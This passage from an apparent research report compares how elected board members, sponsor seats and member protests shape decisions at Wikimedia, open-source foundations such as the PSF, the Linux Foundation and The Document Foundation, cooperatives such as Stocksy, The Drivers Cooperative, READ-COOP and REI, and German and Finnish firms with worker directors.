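A more favourable explanation is that elected trustees are most effective before a proposal becomes public. They know what will anger editors, so they can persuade colleagues to soften or drop a proposal. Losa and Nadzikiewicz's account of the debates before the unanimous vote on the 2025 ballot gives this some support. The foundation's 2025 update also mentions a working group of trustees and experienced editors that was preparing common neutrality standards for every Wikipedia. An elected trustee could easily influence a proposal in that group without outsiders noticing.

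The rename fits this explanation least well, because the board itself had ordered the work. Elected trustees had years of contact with other volunteers and could have warned that editors would object to calling everything "Wikipedia". Either they did not see the problem, or they raised it and were overruled. The 2025 removals look similar, since the trustees' private debates did not prevent the protests that followed.

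The summaries and the disbanded team are weaker evidence about trustees' private influence, because managers may never have asked the board about either. These disputes also would not include any worse idea that elected trustees stopped early. Private influence probably exists, but the public cases show that it often fails to prevent the conflicts where it would be most useful.

### Board seats compared with editors' protests

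| Dispute | What editors did | Recorded role of elected trustees | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, 2020 | Signed an open letter | Voted for the pause and joined the committee on next steps | The name did not change |
| Movement Charter, 2024 | Voted to ratify | Peel supported it; Evenstein Sigalov proposed the refusal | The board refused it and began three pilots |
| Article summaries, 2025 | Objected for eleven days | None reported | Staff put the trial on hold |
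| Ballot removals, 2025 | Signed petitions and called a boycott | Voted for the removals | The removals stood |
| Community Tech, 2026 | Pledged to support a strike | None reported | The team closed, but the annual wishlist is due to return |

Collective action has a stronger record than elected trustees. It stopped a feature, helped stop a new name, and brought back the old form of the wishlist. No elected trustee can be shown to have changed any of the five outcomes.

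Protest also needs fewer people than electing a trustee. In 2024, roughly 1,200 votes guaranteed a seat. The 1,000 people who backed a strike in 2026 would have fallen short of that, and the 330 or so who had signed the 2020 letter by late June would not have come close. Once elected, a trustee has to wait for a meeting and persuade at least half of the other members, while the editors who opposed the summaries got their way in less than two weeks.

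Editors have this power because the foundation depends on their unpaid work. It needs volunteers to tolerate a new feature, correct its mistakes and explain it to newcomers, and administrators can sometimes disable the feature. The foundation does not need their cooperation to dismiss staff, refuse a Charter or remove a name from a ballot, and it conceded much less in those disputes. A strike might change that, but editors only threatened one in their 2026 pledge, and carrying it out would also hurt readers.

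A trustee's vote should also matter most on money, staffing and the bylaws, because the board has legal authority over them. Elected trustees have not used their six votes as a bloc in any of these disputes, and fiduciary duty gives them reason not to. Protesters may still benefit from having elected trustees on the board. Staff briefed the board on the 2020 letter in detail, and a trustee who knew some of the signers would have found it harder to dismiss.

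## Open-source foundations with elected majorities and with sponsor seats

Wikimedia's elected trustees hold only half the board's seats. At the Python Software Foundation (PSF), the OpenStreetMap Foundation (OSMF) and The Document Foundation, the nonprofit behind the free office suite LibreOffice, members elect the whole board. Other open-source foundations reserve seats for sponsors or give sponsors' votes more weight.

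### What sponsors get for their money

In *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?*, Robertson (2026) checked the rules and web pages of nine organisations to count the directors who owed their seats to a payment. Two of the organisations have written rules that reserve seats for sponsors: the PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language for websites, and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects.

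Sponsors hold six of the PHP Foundation's ten seats and could hold seven. Decisions that need a two-thirds majority require seven votes if everyone takes part, so sponsors with six seats need one other director to agree. A seventh seat would let them pass these decisions alone.

The MariaDB Foundation, which supports a database, is harder to classify. It sells places in a pool of possible directors, but its bylaws do not mention the pool. Company representatives hold five of its nine seats, and Robertson could not establish whether they hold those seats because of payments.

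These nine organisations are not a random sample, so the count is not evidence of how common sponsor seats are. Most make software for websites, and the three foundations with fully elected boards are not among them. Members should read the bylaws as well as the sponsorship page, because of the nine, only the TYPO3 Association, whose members support a system for managing websites, puts its promises about sponsors' influence in the same document as its rules on seats.

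The OpenInfra Foundation, which supports software for running data centres, divides its board equally among three groups. According to the foundation's *2027 Governing Board Elections*, individual members elect seven directors, Gold sponsors elect seven, and Platinum sponsors, who pay the most, appoint seven. The directors elected by individual members need the votes of four others for a majority. No company may have more than three people on the board, however they were chosen.

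AlmaLinux, a free operating system, lets sponsors and individuals vote together. A Platinum sponsor has 50 votes and an individual has one, according to *New bylaws, New election process* by AlmaLinux's chair, Vasquez (2026). Two Platinum and four Gold sponsors would together have 160 votes, so 161 individuals could outvote them.

Individual membership in AlmaLinux is free, and a sponsor could ask its employees to join. A committee reviews applications, and only people who were members by 16 July could vote in the election that opened in September 2026. That election was the first under new bylaws. AlmaLinux had cancelled the previous one partway through, in September 2025, after finding that its bylaws and procedures were inconsistent.

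| Organisation | What payment buys | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|
| PHP Foundation | Seats | Sponsors hold 6 of 10 and may hold 7 |
| OpenJS Foundation | Seats | Sponsors hold 4 of 8, or 5 counting the chair; no upper limit |
| OpenInfra Foundation | Seats | Sponsors choose 14 of 21 |
| MariaDB Foundation | Entries in a pool | Companies have 5 of 9; link to payment unknown |
| AlmaLinux | Heavier votes | 50, 15 or 5 votes for each sponsor, 1 for each individual |
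| W3C, which sets web standards | One equal vote per member | Dues-paying members elect 7 of 11 |
| TYPO3 Association | One equal vote per member | No seats tied to payment |
| Drupal Association, Joomla | A logo | No seats tied to payment |

### The Linux Foundation drops two elected seats

The Linux Foundation sponsors developers of the Linux operating system, including its creator, Linus Torvalds. It is a trade association, so it serves the common interests of its member companies. Until 2016, individuals could also join for $99 a year and elect two directors.

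Companies paid much more. Platinum members gave $500,000 a year, according to Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*. Softpedia reported that Platinum members filled ten seats, Gold three and Silver one. Another director came from the developers of the kernel, the core of Linux. *Zemlin on the Linux Foundation's by-law changes* (mjg59, 2016) explained that developers at a conference elected a technical advisory board, whose chair by convention joined the main board.

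In September 2015 Karen Sandler announced that she would run for one of the two Linux Foundation board seats filled by individual members. Sandler ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, the nonprofit where Bradley Kuhn, one of OSI's excluded candidates, also works. On 15 January 2016 the foundation changed its bylaws so that individual members could no longer fill the two seats. Three days later Sandler, apparently unaware of the change, asked for votes in *I'm Running for the Linux Foundation Board of Directors* (2016). The Register's *Linux Foundation quietly scraps individual memberships* (2016) began with a reader who wanted to know why the foundation had cancelled his recurring payment.

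The developer Matthew Garrett suspected that the board wanted to keep Sandler out. The Conservancy was funding a lawsuit against VMware, a corporate member of the Linux Foundation, over the licence that requires companies distributing Linux to share their source code. In a comment on *Garrett* (2016), the news site LWN's summary of his post, someone recalled trying to join about two months earlier and learning that staff were still reworking the individual programme. The change was therefore not a last-minute decision, but Sandler had made her announcement before then.

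Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, replied in a statement that the board had wanted to offer individual supporters better value and to recruit community directors as other leading organisations did. He stressed that the same people remained on the board. Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee, who held the individuals' seats, stayed because the board voted to keep them.

Grant Likely, the kernel developers' director, had voted for the change. Posting as glikely (2016) in *The Linux Foundation changes its bylaws*, he said that the board had discussed it for years and that the individual class was "not functioning well as representation of individual developers". A reader willing to give him the benefit of the doubt asked what had been wrong and how the change improved it, but Likely did not answer in that thread.

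The board's membership had not changed, as Zemlin said, but two elected seats had become appointed ones. The Linux Foundation later replaced Augustin and Garbee with Erica Brescia and Nithya Ruff, who directed open-source strategy at Western Digital. Individuals, who no longer voted for these seats, might have chosen the same two people.

Sandler did not accuse the board of acting against her. In CIO's *Why did Linux Foundation cut independent board seats*, she said the change might not be very big "from a technical perspective", except on hotly contested issues, because the elected directors had been a small minority. She thought the board would lose some of their insight. Neither side cited a decision that the two elected directors had changed. But the two could at least have asked questions that corporate directors had no reason to ask, as Karl Auerbach did at ICANN.

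### Python's directors turn down a government grant

In January 2025 the PSF applied to the US National Science Foundation for $1.5 million over two years. *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal to US government grant* (Pam, 2025) reposts the foundation's statement that it had never sought government money before. SQ Magazine reported that the project would have built tools to automatically screen software uploaded to PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages. Attackers sometimes hide malicious code in such packages.

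The National Science Foundation recommended the project for funding, but the agreement required the PSF to affirm that it did not and would not run programmes that "advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Willison (2025), in *27th October 2025*, noted that this language was new. The restriction covered all the foundation's activities, and the government could have reclaimed money it had already paid, according to Particle.news' *Python Foundation Declines $1.5 Million NSF Grant Over Anti-DEI Terms*.

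Linuxiac's *Python Software Foundation Withdraws $1.5M U.S. Government Grant Over DEI Restrictions* reported that the board voted unanimously to withdraw. The PSF's mission statement commits it to supporting a "diverse and international community" of programmers, and the directors thought accepting the grant's restrictions would break that commitment. They had also looked at how The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches researchers to program, had handled a similar condition.

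The grant would have been the largest the PSF had ever received, adding about 15% a year to an annual budget that CyberScoop put at $5 million. The withdrawal left the screening tools without funding that autumn, and the PSF asked the community for donations.

A board elected entirely by members therefore used its power to put the organisation's stated values ahead of a large sum of money. It is much less clear that the elections changed the outcome. Loren Crary, the deputy executive director, who had helped to lead the application, also called accepting the terms a "betrayal", and there is no sign that directors overruled staff who wanted the money. An appointed board with the same mission statement might well have made the same choice.

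Most of the people who lost out had also not elected the directors. Crary said the project would have protected millions of PyPI users, while fewer than a thousand people vote in a typical PSF election. Members who disagreed could vote against the directors at the next election, but a programmer who downloads a malicious package that the tools would have caught can't do so unless they join.

### LibreOffice's directors and their employers

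At The Document Foundation, members elect the seven directors and the committee that decides who may be a member. Applicants must have done more than three months of verifiable work on the foundation's projects, such as programming or translation, and must reapply every year. These rules should produce well-informed voters, but they also mean that a company with many programmers working on LibreOffice employs many of the people entitled to vote.

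The biggest such company is Collabora, which sells products based on LibreOffice. *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that in late 2021 and early 2022 two directors, Michael Meeks and Cor Nouws, worked for Collabora. A third, Thorsten Behrens, worked for CIB, another company that sells LibreOffice-based software.

The foundation's lawyers later objected to earlier boards' decisions to award paid development work to companies with people on the board, and to let companies use the LibreOffice trademark without charge to sell the software through Apple's and Microsoft's online stores. German law restricts how a charity may benefit private companies, and the foundation feared losing its nonprofit status.

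Meeks replied that directors took no part in decisions on contracts their employers were competing for. By his rough count, Collabora had bid for about 24 contracts in ten years and won about seven. Behrens said the companies had done the work of getting LibreOffice into the stores, and that the board stopped the arrangement in 2022 when it learned of the possible legal problem. He denied that anyone had broken the law.

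Readers can't check most of this, because the foundation has not published its audits or named the auditors. According to an email Nouws shared in a public discussion, the 2023 audit found €20,599.62 misused. That is about 1% of the donations the foundation received in 2025, but losing its nonprofit status could have cost it far more. Meeks has since said that the most recent audit confirms no misuse of funds.

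In response, the foundation's board kept Nouws off the membership committee after members elected him to it in 2024. The board voted 5–2 to give the place to someone else because of Nouws's conflicts of interest and past actions. The committee then refused to renew his membership and that of two other active contributors, which took away their votes.

In January 2026 the board voted 5–1 to adopt bylaws requiring members to resign if they are affiliated with an organisation involved in a legal claim for endangering the foundation. Anyone who refuses can lose their membership and cannot reapply for at least three years. Simon Phipps, who had told OSI's directors why their elections began, also sat on this board and objected. The executive director did not count his vote because it contained a condition.

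The membership committee then removed about 30 people who worked for or with Collabora. It's FOSS's *LibreOffice Drama* cites Collabora's count that seven of the ten most prolific core programmers in LibreOffice's history were among them. Collabora's *TDF ejects its core developers* (2026) says the accused directors acted in good faith on the information they had at the time.

Members should have elected a new board by the end of 2025, and the directors' terms expired in February 2026. The election had still not begun when Brockmeier published his article on 20 April. Directors whose terms were ending changed the membership rules, and the committee then removed a large group of likely opponents from the roll. Behrens called it a "power-grab". Italo Vignoli, writing for the foundation, called the removals a governance safeguard and said a third audit had gone well because of these and other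 measures.

The conflict of interest was real, but the board had narrower ways to deal with it. In 2023 Jean-Baptiste Faure had suggested barring companies with people on the board from bidding for the foundation's contracts. That would have removed the temptation without taking away any programmer's vote. Brockmeier doubted that the foundation needed to go so far. It is still unclear whether any auditor or lawyer specifically recommended the removals.

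Collabora announced that it would focus on a separate, slimmed-down office suite and do less for LibreOffice. In the year before the dispute became public, Collabora's 47 contributors wrote 43% of LibreOffice's patches (code changes). Eight programmers employed by the foundation wrote another 37%, or 4,077 patches, which implies a total of about 11,000. Saunders (2026), in *LibreOffice project and community recap*, counted 11,676 changes from 297 developers in the year to September 2026.

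Development evidently hadn't collapsed, but that year includes several months before the removals, and the total doesn't show whether Collabora's people were still contributing. The foundation had prepared for their departure by hiring more programmers of its own.

Open sponsor seats might have handled Collabora's influence better. Everyone would have known how many directors the company had, and its share would not have grown as it hired more contributors. However, a sponsor's director can have the same conflict of interest over a contract. OpenInfra's limit of three directors per company would not have helped. The 2022 board had two people from Collabora and one from CIB, which was within the limit, but together they held three of the seven seats.

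### Does control of the board reach the software?

In many projects the board manages money, trademarks and staff, while maintainers, the programmers who accept or reject changes, settle technical questions. Electing the whole board therefore does not by itself give members control of the code. LibreOffice Conference's *The foundation behind LibreOffice* (2026) describes The Document Foundation as a trustee that guards the name and the donations while the community makes the software. Python's core developers elect a separate Steering Council to decide what goes into the language.

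The same separation applies to other volunteer work. When OSMF's communications group needed reviving in 2026, the director who liaised with it said she could not lead its meetings because directors should not direct such groups, according to OpenStreetMap Foundation minutes (2026).

Some of the anger at the Linux Foundation in 2016 rested on a misunderstanding. The Register wrote that individual members had felt they had a small say in how Linux was managed. Their two directors could vote on the foundation's plans and spending, but not on whether a change went into Linux.

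Boards influence technology by paying for it. The Document Foundation stopped work on LibreOffice Online, the browser version, in 2022 and recently restarted it. The foundation's own programmers write more than a third of the patches, and the board sets the budget that pays them. OSMF's board hires contractors to improve the map's software.

A board has more direct control when its foundation runs a service. Volunteers who dislike a board's plan for a programming language can refuse to write the code, but the PSF operates the servers that PyPI runs on. When the directors withdrew from the grant, they postponed a change to a service that programmers use every day, and no maintainer had to agree.

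Open-source licences limit even this power. Collabora can take the LibreOffice code and develop it separately, as it has said it will. The foundation keeps the name, which is valuable because many people search for LibreOffice by name in online stores. Behrens said a change to the trademark policy let the foundation ask Apple and Microsoft to remove fraudulent offers from their stores.

### Removing directors and finding new ones

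Elections give members a regular way to replace directors. TYPO3 reported that in April 2026 members of its association did not re-elect two directors, including the vice-president, and chose a newcomer. OpenInfra's individual members can also replace the seven directors they elect, but only a Platinum sponsor can replace the director it appointed.

This works only if enough people stand. OSMF had ten candidates for four seats in 2024, according to OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Annual General Meetings/2024/Election to Board*. In 2026 it had four candidates, three of them already on the board. Directors serve two-year terms, so four seats were probably open again, which would have left voters no real choice. The first question to the candidates in OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Foundation/AGM2026/Election to Board/Answers and manifestos* was about recruiting board members.

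The workload is one likely reason. In *Upcoming board election*, a thread on OpenStreetMap's forum, a director who was probably not standing again said a two-year term takes more than 600 hours of unpaid work, or nearly six hours a week. Another participant advised candidates to allow three to four hours a week for board business and another one or two for following the forum, plus two meetings a month.

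Much of this work is administrative. OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Board/Minutes/2026-05-07* (2026) describes directors discussing how to pay a contractor in Peru who had worked unpaid for a couple of months because the foundation's bank did not make transfers there. One suggestion was for a director to act as an intermediary. The directors also discussed hiring a second systems administrator and drafted a fundraising plan.

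In March, directors decided to start raising money immediately because the foundation had begun to use its reserves, but the campaign had not started by the May meeting. They had also decided not to hire an executive director, which saved a salary but left volunteers with some tasks that the director could have taken over. OpenStreetMap Foundation's *2026 Board Face-to-Face (F2F) in Madrid, Spain* (2026) lists fundraising among the subjects that six directors met to discuss over two days in June.

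Outsiders know about these difficulties because the board publishes detailed minutes, with salaries and some other passages removed. A foundation that publishes less may have the same difficulties.

Sponsor seats could bring in money and directors whose employers pay for their time. At the Eclipse Foundation, which supports tools for programmers, member companies cover the expenses of directors they employ. OSMF has trouble getting large companies to contribute at all. An Uber employee and the head of the mapping company Carto told one director that they preferred to support the Overture Maps Foundation, a map-data project founded by large technology companies. Nothing in the minutes suggests that a board seat would have changed their minds.

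Other kinds of boards, including those outside technology, also have trouble recruiting. CICP's *Board Recruitment, Renewal, and Resilience* reports that in a May 2026 survey of charities, 58% had board vacancies and 43% found it difficult or very difficult to recruit suitable people. Some elected boards do not have this problem. The Django Software Foundation had 19 candidates for its 2026 election.

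Organisers of Django's election reported in *Preparations for 2026 DSF Board elections* that many interested people did not know what the board did from day to day, and that the best explanation available was a long run of meeting minutes. At Matrix, an open messaging network, clearer expectations about the workload initially led several Governing Board members to step down, according to *And that’s a wrap for this 2026 Governing Board election season!* (2026), and the foundation had to replace more of the board than it had planned.

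## Cooperative platforms and companies with elected worker directors

A cooperative belongs to its members, who may be its customers, workers or suppliers, whereas an open-source foundation usually looks after a project for people who don't own it. The cooperative's members elect the directors who legally control the business, usually with one vote each regardless of how much they have invested. Members can also share any surplus or leave it in the business.

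Members of a cooperative own the business but don't vote on every decision. Subvert, a cooperative music platform, divides decisions unusually clearly in its *Governance decision making*. Workers run the service from day to day, and the elected board approves budgets, executive pay and major policies. Members elect the board and vote on changes to the bylaws or a sale of the business. Other cooperatives divide decisions differently, and some give their users much less control of the board than the word "cooperative" suggests.

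### Stocksy's artists elect two directors out of nine

Stocksy, a Canadian cooperative, licenses photographs and other work by its members. Its published rules divide members into three classes, each of which elects its own directors. Class A, which is limited to five advisers, elects up to five directors. Staff elect two directors, and the contributing artists, whose number is unlimited, also elect two.

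When all nine seats are filled, the advisers' directors have a majority. Stocksy states that every Class A member serves on the board, so the advisers in effect elect themselves. People authorised by the directors or the company's leadership decide who can become a member. The advisers' directors therefore come close to choosing their own successors, even though Stocksy has legal members.

The board also has some control over the artists' two seats. It sets the qualifications for candidates and checks whether they meet them, breaks ties, and can remove a director it decides is not doing the job.

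Stocksy's artists have more power when the whole membership votes on a resolution, because every member has one vote regardless of class. In 2018 members removed a limit of 1,000 artists, according to Stocksy's *Is there a limit on the number of Co-op members*. This affected artists' pay, since newcomers compete with existing members for sales, although a larger collection may also attract more buyers. Because members made this decision themselves, it is better evidence for direct votes than for elected directors.

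Stocksy's headquarters decides how to carry out passed resolutions, and in what order. Shareable's *Platform consensus* reports that the board became worried about a backlog and asked members what they wanted from the voting system. Holly Clark, an artist on the board, helped to design a new one. Her contribution is documented, but the rest of the board already wanted to fix the voting procedure.

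A meeting of all members needs only 10% of them to take part, with at least one from each class. The quorum for a meeting of artists alone is also 10%.

### The Drivers Cooperative and its two boards

Erik Forman, a former labour organiser, founded The Drivers Cooperative in New York in 2020 with driver Ken Lewis and former Uber manager Alissa Orlando. They wanted to compete with Uber and Lyft by letting drivers own the business. The cooperative promised drivers "democratic control over the decisions that affect their lives" in *Driver-owned rideshare is live in NYC*. It grew to more than 9,000 members, according to the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *How the Drivers Cooperative Is Helping Immigrant Workers Reclaim Their Power*.

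Drivers made up half of The Drivers Cooperative's member-elected board of directors, according to the Aspen Institute profile *Erik Forman, Co-Founder, The Drivers Cooperative*. They also elected a separate Driver Board, which approved new driver members, adopted the operating manual and disciplined drivers who broke its rules. Forman said in the Mozilla Foundation's *Move Over Uber, These Drivers Are Taking Ownership of Their Industry* that elected drivers would look into complaints about a trip and talk to the driver, instead of leaving the decision to a secret algorithm. This is the most plausible effect of driver control, because drivers who lose access to an app can lose their living. The founders designed the arrangement, but it relied on elected drivers to carry it out.

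The Driver Board could only advise on money. That became important when drivers began to doubt the cooperative's main promise, a guaranteed $30 an hour. For *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share*, Khafagy (2024) interviewed ten current and former workers, and three drivers said they had earned less. A former data engineer said the early software recorded trips but could not track how long drivers worked. The cooperative insisted the guarantee was real. It said it had paid drivers about $9 million for trips by November 2023, plus $225,116.52 to bring people up to $30 an hour.

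In May 2023, sixteen members of the Driver Board wrote to the board of directors, asking it to remove Forman as president. They alleged that he had spent $2.4 million in loans and $800,000 in grants without their oversight, and that the cooperative was losing $50,000 a month. The bylaws did not require him to consult Driver Board members about spending. The board of directors said it was "completely false" that the cooperative was losing money.

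The two sides also disagreed about access to the accounts. Robert Sanchez, a former Driver Board member, said Forman had refused to let that board see the books, while Forman said any member could review them. Karl Auerbach had settled a similar dispute at ICANN by using a director's legal right to inspect records. Sanchez could not rely on that right because he sat on an advisory body.

Mike Brown, a current Driver Board member, told Khafagy that the letter achieved nothing and that "it was like the drivers were powerless". The two boards then discussed merging, which might have given drivers more say over the business, but the talks collapsed in December 2023. That month two directors, Mohammad Hossen and Mariama Ouedraogo, declared a 90-day state of emergency and extended their own terms by three years. Khafagy found no such power in the current bylaws. Forman stepped down as president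 and Hossen replaced him. An anonymous Driver Board member said the promised elections had still not taken place by September 2024.

Some of this trouble had little to do with elections. The cooperative was a new business with poor software and little money, and its technical staff had resigned together in July 2022. But the structure made the conflict harder to resolve. The body made up entirely of elected drivers could complain about the finances but not change them, and the legal board could postpone the election that might have replaced its members. Members of The Document Foundation faced a similar problem in 2026, when their directors' terms expired without an election.

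### READ-COOP's members and the users outside it

READ-COOP runs Transkribus, an AI service that turns images of handwritten and printed historical documents into searchable text. Universities developed the service with €10.6 million in European research grants. When the money ran out in 2019, the universities and other supporters founded the cooperative to keep the service going.

READ-COOP is a European Cooperative Society, a legal form for cooperatives that operate across EU borders. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1435/2003* (2003) requires these societies to have a general meeting of members and a governing board. READ-COOP's *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE* (2022) provide for two to five directors. The general meeting elects directors for up to three years and can dismiss them. The board proposes candidates, and any member can do so too. The statutes also allow employees to send their own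 representatives to the board under a European directive.

An individual buys one share for €250 and gets one vote. An institution needs four shares for each vote and can have up to five votes. Investors who don't use the service can together hold at most a quarter of the votes.

Between elections, members holding a tenth of the votes can also call a general meeting or add an item to its agenda. If a tenth of the members request specific information in writing, the board must send it to all members within four weeks, subject to any duty of confidentiality. By comparison, Auerbach waited nine months at ICANN just to receive a procedure for requesting records.

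The fullest account of how this works is by Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*. Most of them belonged to READ-COOP's board, so they were assessing their own organisation, but the journal published two critical reviews alongside the article. One reviewer, Trebor Scholz, who studies platform cooperatives, found the first version's participation figure almost unbelievable. It appeared to show that 84% of members attended monthly meetings, when in fact 84% of the people who answered a survey had attended at least one. The revised article added attendance records for the annual general meetings:

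| Year | Members | Members present or represented by proxy | Votes present or represented by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 55 | 62% | 82% |
| 2021 | 87 | 56% | 69% |
| 2022 | 113 | 36% | 54% |
| 2023 | 147 | 39% | 51% |
| 2024 | 209 | 29% | 36% |
| 2025 | 255 | 29% | 41% |

Participation is high for a cooperative, but the share of members attending has halved as the organisation has grown. Attendees' share of the votes is always larger than their share of the membership, which suggests that institutions with several votes are more likely to attend than individuals. Certain major resolutions require members with half of the votes to be present or represented. The 2024 and 2025 meetings fell short of this, so to pass such a resolution the board would have had to call a second meeting, which can decide regardless of how many people attend.

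Members most likely influenced decisions about fees. In January 2024 READ-COOP replaced a single allowance of 500 free credits with 100 free credits every month, which gives more to people who use the service regularly but lightly. Andy Stauder, then the managing director, said in 2023 that the cooperative had asked members about changes to the pricing system and "took to heart" their feedback. But READ-COOP has not described what it would have charged without that feedback, and a conventional company might also ask its best customers before raising prices.

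Control over data is more contentious. When people correct Transkribus's transcriptions, READ-COOP can use the corrections to improve models that it offers to other customers. Terras and colleagues say it does this openly and with consent. They defend keeping the models closed, arguing that the cooperative depends on income from them and that larger AI companies could copy anything it published.

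The second reviewer, Thibault Clérice, helps develop a competing tool and did not approve the article. He pointed out that until 2024 the terms of service allowed users to export models they had trained themselves. READ-COOP then deleted the clause, apparently without telling users, although as far as he knew it had never made such exports possible. In their published reply, Terras and colleagues explained why the models stay closed but not why the clause was deleted. They added that anyone who wanted a say could join and vote on how the cooperative uses its technology.

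Very few Transkribus users have become members of READ-COOP. In October 2024, the cooperative had 227 members and Transkribus had 235,000 registered accounts, or about one member for every thousand accounts. Many members are institutions whose staff use the service, so the ratio understates how many people they represent. But a hobbyist who corrects transcriptions at home has to pay €250, plus an annual fee of €62.50, to vote on what happens to the results.

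Even among those who joined, few gave influence as a reason. Of the 34 members who answered the survey, three mentioned shaping the cooperative's future, while seven mentioned the discount. Most respondents were early members, who were probably more interested in governance than later members.

The general meeting makes the final decision on any merger or change of legal form, so READ-COOP's directors could not turn it into an ordinary company on their own. This may be the strongest protection membership provides. Scholz warned against treating READ-COOP as a model for other cooperatives, since few of them start with a working product and millions of euros in public grants.

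### REI's members reject the board's candidates

Large consumer cooperatives have far more members than these platforms, and a much smaller share of their members take part in governance. Terras and colleagues cite earlier research that found at least 95% of cooperative members take no part in it. Scholz put participation in larger cooperatives at around 10%, even in those considered successful.

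Turnout at REI, an American outdoor equipment retailer, is probably well below both figures. About 65,500 people voted in its 2019 board election, the last for which it published a count, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *REI Co-op Members Back Workers, Reject Board-Imposed Candidate Slate*. REI has well over ten million lifetime members, so fewer than 1% voted, although many of the others had probably stopped shopping there.

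Any REI member can apply to be a director, but a committee of the board chooses the final candidates. According to REI (2025), the committee looks for people with experience running businesses of a similar size. In 2025 the committee put forward three candidates for three seats, two of them sitting directors. The union that represents some of REI's workers wanted two of its own candidates on the ballot. REI refused, although more than 10,000 people had signed in support of them, according to Co-op News' *REI members reject all three board candidates in election*.

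REI's election had only one candidate per seat, but members could still reject a candidate if enough of them withheld their votes. The union urged members to do this, and all three candidates lost.

Nobody outside REI knows by how much the candidates lost. Nonprofit Quarterly reports the union's estimate that about 115,000 people voted to withhold. But the union's own statement, UFCW's *REI Members Reject Corporate-Backed Candidates in Historic Board Election* (2025), gives a similar number for the members it had sent to the voting website. Some of them may not have voted, and other people may have voted against the candidates without the union's help. If the estimate is roughly right, far more people voted than in 2019, but they were still a tiny share of the membership.

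Members exercised real power in this vote, since two directors lost their seats against the board's wishes. But members could only reject the board's candidates, and the board still controlled who would stand next time. At the following election, REI filled seats with new directors, including Charles Sams, a former head of the US National Park Service, according to Shop-Eat-Surf-Outdoor's *REI Co-op Adds Board Members and Shares Union Talk Update*.

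The union's campaign also raises the question of whose interests the vote served. REI belongs to its customers, while a union exists to improve its members' pay and conditions, which may raise prices. But the union campaigned openly, and customers can reasonably care how their cooperative treats its staff.

### A German reform that split companies by date

The best evidence on the effect of elected directors comes from ordinary companies that were legally required to accept worker directors. Comparing cooperatives with ordinary companies can't isolate that effect, because people who set up cooperatives probably differ from other founders in many ways.

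Many German companies have to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In August 1994 Germany abolished this requirement for certain newly incorporated stock corporations but kept it for those that already existed. Two otherwise similar companies could therefore have different boards for decades because one had incorporated a few months earlier. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) used this difference as a natural experiment.

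Older companies may differ from newer ones for other reasons, such as having had longer to grow. As a check, Jäger and colleagues also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules did not change in 1994:

| | Incorporated before the cutoff | Incorporated after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stock corporations | Workers must have a third of the seats | No such requirement |
| Limited liability companies | Rules unaffected by the reform | Same rules as before |

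The estimated effect of worker seats is then

(older stock corporations − newer stock corporations) − (older limited companies − newer limited companies)

Suppose wages are 3% higher in the older stock corporations than in the newer ones. If the older limited companies also pay 3% more than the newer ones, the estimate is zero, because age alone can explain the difference.

Jäger and colleagues found that worker directors in German companies had no effect on the level of wages or on how wages varied between workers, and did not increase workers' share of company income, according to NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*. They used social security records that cover German employees and their employers. The results were the same in companies with particularly flexible wages, where worker directors might have had more influence than in the many German companies that follow industry-wide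 wage agreements.

The study also found no sign that worker directors reduce investment. Economists had worried that they would because, according to the "hold-up" theory, owners invest less if workers can demand a share of the returns once the money is spent. A summary published with the study reports that companies with worker directors had 40 to 50% larger capital stocks (buildings, machinery and other equipment) in the long term.

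The size of that effect is uncertain. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) concluded in an earlier version that worker seats raise investment, but in the later abstract they wrote more cautiously that the seats do so "if anything". The evidence against a large fall in investment is therefore stronger than the evidence for a large rise.

In the earlier version, companies with worker directors also outsourced less work and employed a moderately larger share of skilled workers, according to the abstract reproduced in Jäger, Schoefer and Heining's *Labor in the Boardroom*. There was no clear effect on profits or borrowing costs. Less outsourcing probably matters to employees who fear losing their jobs to a contractor, but it is only an indirect measure of job quality.

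The reform may have changed who formed stock corporations. Founders who disliked worker directors had more reason to choose that legal form after August 1994. If they also ran their companies differently, part of the measured effect could come from the founders. Comparing companies formed close to the cutoff reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Finland's measures of job quality

In *Voice at Work* (2021), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer looked at job quality more directly by studying a Finnish law that gave workers a right to representation in company decision-making from 1991. The law applied to companies with at least 150 employees, so they could compare changes in those companies with changes in smaller ones.

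The study tested an old idea in economics, that people who can complain effectively are less likely to leave. If that were true here, resignations should have fallen after the law took effect, but they did not change. The study found at most small improvements in job security, health, wages and workers' own opinions of their jobs. Companies became slightly more productive and slightly more likely to survive, so the law does not appear to have harmed them.

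### Weak seats or shared interests

Small effects could mean that worker directors have too little power. A third of the seats is not enough to win a vote if the other directors vote together, and managers can prepare a decision long before it reaches the board. Worker directors also have a legal duty to the company, which may stop them from pressing for higher wages at its expense.

Workers and owners may instead have already wanted much the same things. A company that needs skilled staff has reason to treat them well even if they have no vote on its board, and German and Finnish workers have unions and other ways to be heard. If so, even a powerful worker director might find little to correct.

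If the directors lack power, giving workers half of the board should produce larger effects, but if interests already match, it should make little difference. Neither study tests this, since both look at minority representation.

The German results on investment and outsourcing are evidence that the seats have some effect. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) suggest two ways in which worker directors might increase investment. They may bargain for new equipment, which makes their jobs more secure, or regular meetings may help workers and owners trust each other. Interviews and surveys in the Finnish study support the second explanation, because they indicated that representation did more to help people share information than to increase workers' power.

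Averages can also hide important individual cases. If one worker director in fifty stopped a disastrous takeover, the effect on average wages would be too small to detect. Neither study counts changed decisions or newly published information, the main signs of accomplishment in the cases of elected user directors.

### How far worker seats resemble user seats

Worker directors and user directors are in a similar position on a board. Both are usually in the minority, owe a legal duty to the organisation, and depend on managers for much of their information.

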